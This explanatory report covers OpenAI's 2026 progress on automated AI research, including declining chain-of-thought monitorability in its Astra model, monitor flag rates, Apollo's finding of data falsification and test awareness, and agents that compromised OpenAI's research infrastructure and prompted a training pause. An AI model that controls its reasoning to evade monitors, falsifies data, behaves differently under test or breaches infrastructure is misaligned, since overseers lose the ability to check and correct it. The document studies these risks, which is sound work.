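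Astra also had much more control over its reasoning. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Reinforcement learning now increased this control, whereas in the earlier study it had reduced it. OpenAI was still investigating why, but was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning.

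OpenAI released the model anyway because its tests found Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's actions as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. But OpenAI's monitors read reasoning as well as actions, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning revealed less. In one simulated task, Apollo Research also found that Astra falsified data far less than Sol. However, Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often noted that it might be in a test.

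Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* three days after the release. Fortune (2026) covered it alongside new OpenAI data on how much AI agents were speeding up research. He wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which blurs the boundary around the reasoning.
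- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and controlling it.
- Better initial training lets models do more without writing any reasoning at all.

Earlier research had pointed to each of these dangers. The joint paper had warned about indirect pressure on the reasoning, the 2026 study had measured models' control over it, and the December evaluations had found that larger models were harder to monitor than smaller models of the same ability. The last two dangers result largely from models becoming more capable, so OpenAI cannot preserve the method just by leaving the reasoning unsupervised.

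Architecture was a more contested explanation for the decline. Just before the essay appeared, The Information reported that Astra used a technique that lets a model process the same text several times internally, which leaves less of its thinking visible. Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that the decline did not depend on changes in architecture.

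Pachocki hoped that OpenAI could still improve monitoring. He proposed studying how different training objectives interact, and giving monitors direct access to a network's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. These were research directions that had not yet produced results to offset the decline. He expected AI progress in general to be increasingly limited by how far monitoring could be trusted.

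He also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily until they shared minimum safety standards. He thought governments or other outside bodies should then turn companies' own safety policies into mandatory requirements for further development, which independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

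Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", but that broader action was necessary. The company was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier, although he did not think that greatly accelerating the field was the right collective choice. He thought the best argument for building smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other AI, but he warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness.

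A company in that position has a strong reason to keep going until its competitors stop too. OpenAI did promise in Astra's system card not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment holds up in new situations. It did not specify the limit, so outsiders could not tell how close Astra had come to it.

The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the essay one of the best pieces of writing on the situation. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for recursive self-improvement, welcomed voluntary slowdowns but doubted that every company would slow down when necessary. Carroll wanted shared safety standards and enough transparency for others to see whether companies met them.

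People at OpenAI and its foundation disagreed about how much to rely on readable reasoning. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called it "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety" and thought it was certain to fail eventually. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this was no reason to give up something useful before a replacement existed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also opposed giving it up, calling it the best current tool for safety. Achiam's point is about the long term, so both sides could be right, but Astra's results suggest there may be little time to find a replacement.

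### Cooperation between companies

During the livestream, a viewer asked whether OpenAI would work with its competitors on research and safety. In his reply, which included his remark about the whole world studying recursive self-improvement, Altman welcomed such collaboration and said companies would need to share safety techniques and standards. Pachocki said OpenAI had already begun studying chain-of-thought faithfulness with researchers at Google, Anthropic and other companies, and had started discussing industry norms.

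The results on monitoring were limited. In 2026 the conference paper *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposed four indicators for companies to publish, covering the quality of the reasoning and how much it helps monitors. The researchers audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none disclosed all four. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third author of the joint paper, Jasmine Wang, in October 2026, saying that they had broken rules on sensitive information. Balesni, who had been doing cross-company work on preserving monitoring, said they were fired for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term interests.

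Broader cooperation seems to have begun only in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reported in mid-September that the three companies' safety partnerships had been active for several weeks, according to OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane. The companies were also discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traced those talks to a July essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Such tests, like the Safety and Security Committee's express power to halt releases, might not apply to an automated researcher that a company used only internally.

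That September, Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI development needed to slow down. Competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Donald Trump were obstacles to a coordinated effort, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The accord relies on internal controls and independent audits and leaves the industry to regulate itself, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It falls well short of the mandatory standards Pachocki had asked for. Outside audits could still give the public better evidence than companies' own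 reports, depending on what the auditors may examine and publish. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, with deadlines for control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

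## What became of the goals, the spending plans and the structure by December 2026

On 6 September 2026, the day Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI announced that it had built its automated research intern on time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported "strong progress" towards building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

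### How the wording changed

On the livestream, Pachocki said the interns would "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers but did not say what tasks they would do. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, a summary of an interview Pachocki gave MIT Technology Review before the deadline, describes an intern that could independently handle tasks taking a person a few days. The September definition kept that task length but had the intern work under human direction. Few people would call an agent independent if someone had to correct it several times a day, but such an agent could meet the September definition.

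The goal for March 2028 also became less definite. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". They still listed an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals. But the goal on the livestream was a system that could deliver a large project autonomously, and AI could do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research without any system being able to do that. Altman and Pachocki also did not say whether they would measure the fraction in hours, experiments or results.

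Some of this change may reflect a different view of what is desirable rather than lower expectations. Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. In September OpenAI returned to the plainer goal of an automated researcher by March 2028, but specified that it would work under human supervision.

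### Agent running time and research output

Most of OpenAI's evidence came from records of how its research staff used coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. At the start of 2026 the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth a day by November.

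OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people worked. OpenAI was measuring how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, but Kahn (2026) mistakenly wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that they were producing more than three days of "research output" for each day the human researchers worked.

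If a researcher works an eight-hour day and keeps four agents running for a little over six hours each, the agents run for about 25 hours in total, or 3.1 workdays. The figure is the same whether they solve four problems, attempt one problem four times or spend the whole time on a mistake. Running time can also understate what agents do, since an agent may write in minutes a program that would take a person hours. Jungco (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the figure doesn't measure how many researchers the agents could replace, though it may sound like three additional researchers.

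The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. This is closer to a measure of research, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown much since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. It also warned that as agents take over some tasks, the tasks they cannot do will take up more of researchers' time and limit progress. For example, if writing code takes a third of a project's time and agents make it instant, the project still takes two-thirds as long.

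### How often the agents succeeded

Success rates are better evidence for the intern claim. OpenAI took a random 2% sample of conversations from January to July and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, but in the previous six months over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, which could be anything from a small hint to a rescue.

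OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This was sensible for measuring success, but it probably made the agents look better than they would on research as a whole, where it is often hard to tell whether an idea has worked.

OpenAI published newer results on 18 November in a follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

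| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates at least doubled in seven months. They varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models for users.

These figures make OpenAI's claim defensible, but only because its definition allows for human direction. An agent that completes about a third of day-long tasks unaided probably completes fewer of those that take several days. OpenAI said only that the intern "can" do such tasks, and did not say what success rate would count as reaching the goal. The livestream's original test was whether the intern meaningfully accelerates researchers, and on that point OpenAI wrote that its data were consistent with an impression many of its staff already had.

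The agents had become useful for some work. Fewer people came to the office hours of several teams that helped colleagues troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and as far as OpenAI knew, people had not moved their questions to another channel staffed by humans.

OpenAI used a classification by the research organisation Epoch AI to sort the agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring grew notably by August. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the text the agents produced. Planning may take few words even when it matters a lot, so its small share is weak evidence about the agents' influence. But OpenAI also wrote that people still set its research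 priorities and judged which results to pursue.

### Reactions to the intern claim

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself. That objection is fair, since OpenAI published the definition in the same announcement that claimed success. Gear Live also noted how much the claimed success depended on the tasks being well defined, a person steering, and the work lasting days instead of months. But without the announcement, outsiders would have known much less about how far the company had automated its own research. Members of the team behind the announcement asked other AI companies to publish similar data.

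Willison joked that recursive self-improvement seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI". He thought the growth in agent use matched what had happened to programmers nearly everywhere in 2026. If so, some of the change inside OpenAI came from tools that its competitors and customers also had, and would not necessarily give OpenAI a lead.

METR's November tests covered some of the work that OpenAI's definition leaves out. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to a task such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was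 good.

The models were also improving at this work. METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expected trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Progress on these tasks matters for OpenAI's March 2028 goal because an autonomous researcher would need to judge which projects are worth doing, or at least notice when one isn't making progress.

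### The training pause of July and August 2026

OpenAI's research data also reflected the effects of the Hugging Face incident. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used in training to provide containers, which are isolated environments where agents can run programs. It brought the service back with much tighter restrictions, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. Some other research resumed under stronger controls. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing used for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

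On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra again after finding preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Staff could run it only in higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that total computing for this work fell by about 2%.

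The pause shows that OpenAI was willing to delay its most important model for safety reasons. But the August data show that restricting a single model may hardly slow the company's research as a whole, because researchers can move the computing power to other models. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, writing that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to computing power affected by new controls.

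### Did AI research speed up?

In November OpenAI published a different kind of evidence about its progress, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. For each piece of text, the model assigns a probability *p* to what actually comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, so a lower number means better predictions.

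According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next piece of text. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, where the probability would be about 50%.

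Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data covered 13 models tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years, while at the new rate it would take about five months. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

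The timing of this break makes the research intern an unlikely cause. It came in February, soon after a period when the median researcher was making only modest use of agents. METR also dated the models by their release, so OpenAI must have done much of the work on the first improved models even earlier. Agents may have contributed more to the models released later in the year.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offered a simpler explanation, which was that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied the human research accumulated over that period all at once, using computing power that had since become available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, in similar terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the loss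 had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits gw's account. If gw is right, some of the sudden improvement was a one-off, and the rate of improvement since February is a poor guide to 2027.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that the test set was small. He also raised a concern that OpenAI might not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces, which can affect the score.

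Other measures did not speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of 5 December on the discrepancy. METR found no matching break in two broad indexes of model capability, Epoch's and its own. It suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. A model could therefore improve on benchmarks while its loss barely changed, which would explain why the indexes kept rising before 2026 while the loss was almost flat.

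Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) pointed out that loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, such as skill at science problems and coding. Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but METR found the change less distinct than OpenAI's. The companies used different test data, so their figures are not directly comparable.

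Pachocki published the data mainly to help companies agree on when to slow down. He proposed that they set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the discussion but thought a loss-based limit had drawbacks that other measures would need to address.

Pachocki also wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That would be before the March 2028 deadline, but he did not say that OpenAI would have its automated researcher early.

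### The forecast of scientific discoveries

Altman's forecast for science was too cautious, at least in mathematics. On the livestream he had called small discoveries plausible in 2026, with medium or perhaps larger ones by 2028. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of open questions in mathematics. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it built on.

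Then, in papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, by constructing spaces that can be matched continuously but not smoothly with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. This and the Yang–Mills proof are both more than small discoveries by ordinary standards, and both came well before 2028.

However, the forecast was about science in general, and mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof line by line. Testing a proposed drug in patients takes years, however quickly a model generates the idea. The mathematical results therefore provide less evidence about Altman's hope of compressing 200 years of scientific progress into 20. They are also only partial evidence for the automated researcher, which would have to choose its own questions and run experiments as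 well as solve problems that people already consider important.

### Spending plans and the structure

OpenAI's spending figures changed several times after the livestream. In February 2026 it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Press reports put its planned computing spending at $750 billion in July and $856 billion in September. If all three figures cover the same costs and years, the plan grew by about 43% in seven months.

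The $1.4 trillion that Altman announced was a total obligation payable over "many years", while the February plan stops at 2030, so the difference between the $1.4 trillion and any of the other figures can't be read as an amount that OpenAI cancelled. If OpenAI signed a ten-year, $100 billion contract starting in 2026, with equal payments each year, the whole $100 billion would count towards its total obligations, but only $50 billion would fall due by the end of 2030. A spending plan may also include computing that the company expects to need but has not yet ordered.

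In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering, which Altman had called its most likely path. Regulators review the draft documents in a confidential filing before the public sees them, so outsiders did not immediately get the accounts they would need to judge whether OpenAI could afford its plans. Selling new shares would dilute the Foundation's stake but would not affect its right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors.

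The Safety and Security Committee exists to oversee decisions like the summer's training pause. In its September account, OpenAI described the pause and the restrictions on Astra as the company's own decisions and did not mention the committee or the Foundation. The committee may have been involved privately, but the account gives no evidence of how the committee uses its powers when a safety decision delays an important model.
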